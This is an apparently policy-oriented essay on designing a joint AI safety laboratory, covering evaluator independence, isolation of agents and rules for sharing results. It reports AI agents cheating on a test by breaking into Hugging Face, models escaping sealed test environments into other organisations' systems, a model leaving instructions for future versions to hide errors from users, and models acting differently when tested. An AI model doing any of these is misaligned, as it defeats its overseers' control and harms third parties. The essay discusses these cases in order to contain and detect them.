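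Critics say this falls short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but also thinks it falls short of the pledge. Under the terms he quotes, Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

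Independence is a problem for both METR and Accenture as evaluators of Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic will also pay Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate it, but the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

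A joint laboratory could be more independent, because governments would pay for it and could make access a condition of public contracts or computing power. But a company may trust six people from a familiar non-profit more than sixty from several governments, so the laboratory could start with a small team inside the company. The contract should guarantee access until the study ends, let the team publish a list of refusals, and require the unredacted findings to go to a few officials who can act on them.

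### Keeping agents inside the laboratory

Security plans, which used to concentrate on keeping thieves out, also need to contain the models themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed, then entered other organisations' systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

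A joint safety laboratory would run this kind of test, perhaps on several companies' models in one building. An agent that escaped its test might reach the internet and another company's weights. If it broke into a foreign hospital's computers, that country's government might suspect the laboratory's member states of ordering the attack.

The most dangerous tests should run on machines with no physical connection to any outside network, because isolation that relies on software can fail if someone gets a setting wrong. Each company's models should have separate machines and passwords. Before testing an agent, the laboratory should pay human hackers to try to break out of the test environment, starting with the same access the agent will have. One person on every shift should have the authority to stop a test without asking the director, and should have a list of whom to call in other countries.

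Staff also need to check for messages that models leave behind. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol had begun writing instructions telling future versions to hide errors from users. A laboratory that reuses files from one test to the next could accidentally pass on such messages, so it should wipe the machines between tests.

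Isolation makes the tests less realistic, because an agent with no internet connection can't show what it would do online. The laboratory can build imitation websites and companies for it to explore. But Apollo and OpenAI have found that models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a poor imitation could make a dangerous agent look safe. Good imitations will take engineers and money that the founders may not have planned for.

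### How CERN and the Human Genome Project shared their work

CERN's physicists publish papers that anyone can read for free, in keeping with its convention. Under a policy from 2020, the main experiments at the Large Hadron Collider start to release usable data about five years after collecting them, which gives the people who built the detectors time to make the first discoveries.

CERN is more flexible about inventions. In 1993 it put the software for the World Wide Web in the public domain, so anyone could build a website without paying CERN. It licenses some other technology to companies, including Medipix chips, which were developed from particle detector technology and can produce colour X-ray images for medicine.

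The Human Genome Project shared its data much faster. In February 1996, its leaders met in Bermuda and agreed that the laboratories should put every assembled stretch of DNA longer than 1,000 letters in a public database, preferably within 24 hours. Someone looking for the gene behind a disease could use the data the next day, without waiting for a paper or paying for a licence.

In 1998, the biologist Craig Venter helped found Celera, a company that promised to finish sequencing the human genome in three years and planned to sell access to its database. Celera could add the public project's data to its own, but the public researchers couldn't do the same with Celera's. The public project sped up and focused on producing a rough draft first. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project completed its version in 2003.

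Openness didn't prevent this race, but it limited how much of the genome a company could control. The economist Heidi Williams later found that Celera's restrictions reduced research and product development by about 20–30% for the genes they covered. The effect lasted even after the public project sequenced the same genes and made them free to use.

Neither policy would work for everything an AI laboratory discovers. Unlike the mass of the Higgs boson, a method for training better hacking agents might be used to attack a hospital. Most AI data would also be useless by the end of CERN's five-year delay. Daily release would suit ordinary test results and reports of failures, if developers had time to fix any dangerous flaw first.

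The Celera problem would also return, because AI companies could use everything the laboratory published while keeping their own work secret. That is fine for methods that make models safer, since the laboratory wants every company to use them. But if the laboratory published methods that mainly make models more capable, the public would be paying to speed up the race.

Licensing could help with results that do both. CERN can charge companies for licenses, but an AI laboratory could require good conduct instead of money. For example, a developer might receive a training method on the condition that it protects its model weights well and reports whether the method works.

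### A rule for sorting results

Researchers could sort each result by asking two questions:

1. **Would it help a small group cause serious harm, beyond what is already public?** If so, the laboratory withholds it from everyone except the people who can fix the problem.
2. **Would it bring more capable models much closer, or reveal a partner's secrets?** If so, the laboratory shares it only with members that meet its security rules.

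If both answers are no, the laboratory publishes. The independent panel that rules on commercial results should also decide disputed cases. Before sorting results, researchers should try to separate the useful finding from the dangerous detail. Doubt justifies a delay because the laboratory can't take back a publication, but a decision to withhold should expire after six months unless the panel renews it.

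The members need to put a number on "much closer". Ho and colleagues cite estimates from 2022 and 2023 that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a method that cuts training costs by 20% is worth about ten weeks of ordinary progress, and one that cuts them by 90% is worth two years. If the members set the limit at six months, they would publish methods that cut training costs by up to about 44%. They should update the estimate every year, because progress may become much faster or slower.

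Deciding whether to publish a **testing method** is usually easy. If the laboratory has a new way to check whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in files, it should publish the method, the average scores and the known errors. It should share some of the exact tasks only with members' safety institutes, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. If a task contains an attack that works on real products, the laboratory should tell the companies involved and withhold the task until they have fixed the flaw.

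Deciding whether to publish a **training method** is harder. If a method makes agents ignore hidden instructions and also cuts training costs by 20%, the laboratory should publish it, because the side effect is small and keeping the method among members would leave everyone else's agents easy to hijack. If the method cuts costs by 90%, the laboratory should look for a version that keeps only the safety benefit. If there isn't one, it should publish the evidence that the method works and license the details to developers with good security.

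Whether the laboratory should publish **a set of weights** depends on what people can already download. It should withhold the weights of a frontier model even from member governments and let their researchers use the model on the laboratory's machines. But it could publish a small model that it has trained to deceive people, if the model is no more capable than existing open ones. Researchers elsewhere could then practise finding the deception.

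### Signs that access or sharing is failing

Founders should track how many months separate the newest model their researchers can study from the newest one a developer is using internally. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's investigation covered three unreleased Anthropic models that had finished training between July and October 2026. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress had hardly accelerated apart from one jump. An old model may be good enough for developing an interpretability method, but a laboratory that has only old models can't warn its members about new dangers.

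The laboratory should also treat it as a bad sign if a company's staff stop volunteering information. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Whatever the reason, their former colleagues may now be more reluctant to speak up. Access agreements should protect employees who answer an evaluator's questions honestly.

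Members may also withhold results from one another. A government might share routine findings and keep the valuable ones for its own companies, and its partners might not find out until a product appeared. Medicine has a similar problem with drug trials that go unpublished when the results are disappointing, so many countries require researchers to register a trial before it begins. A joint laboratory could keep a private register of its experiments, with a deadline for each team to report its results. The other members could then see which results were missing and ask for them.
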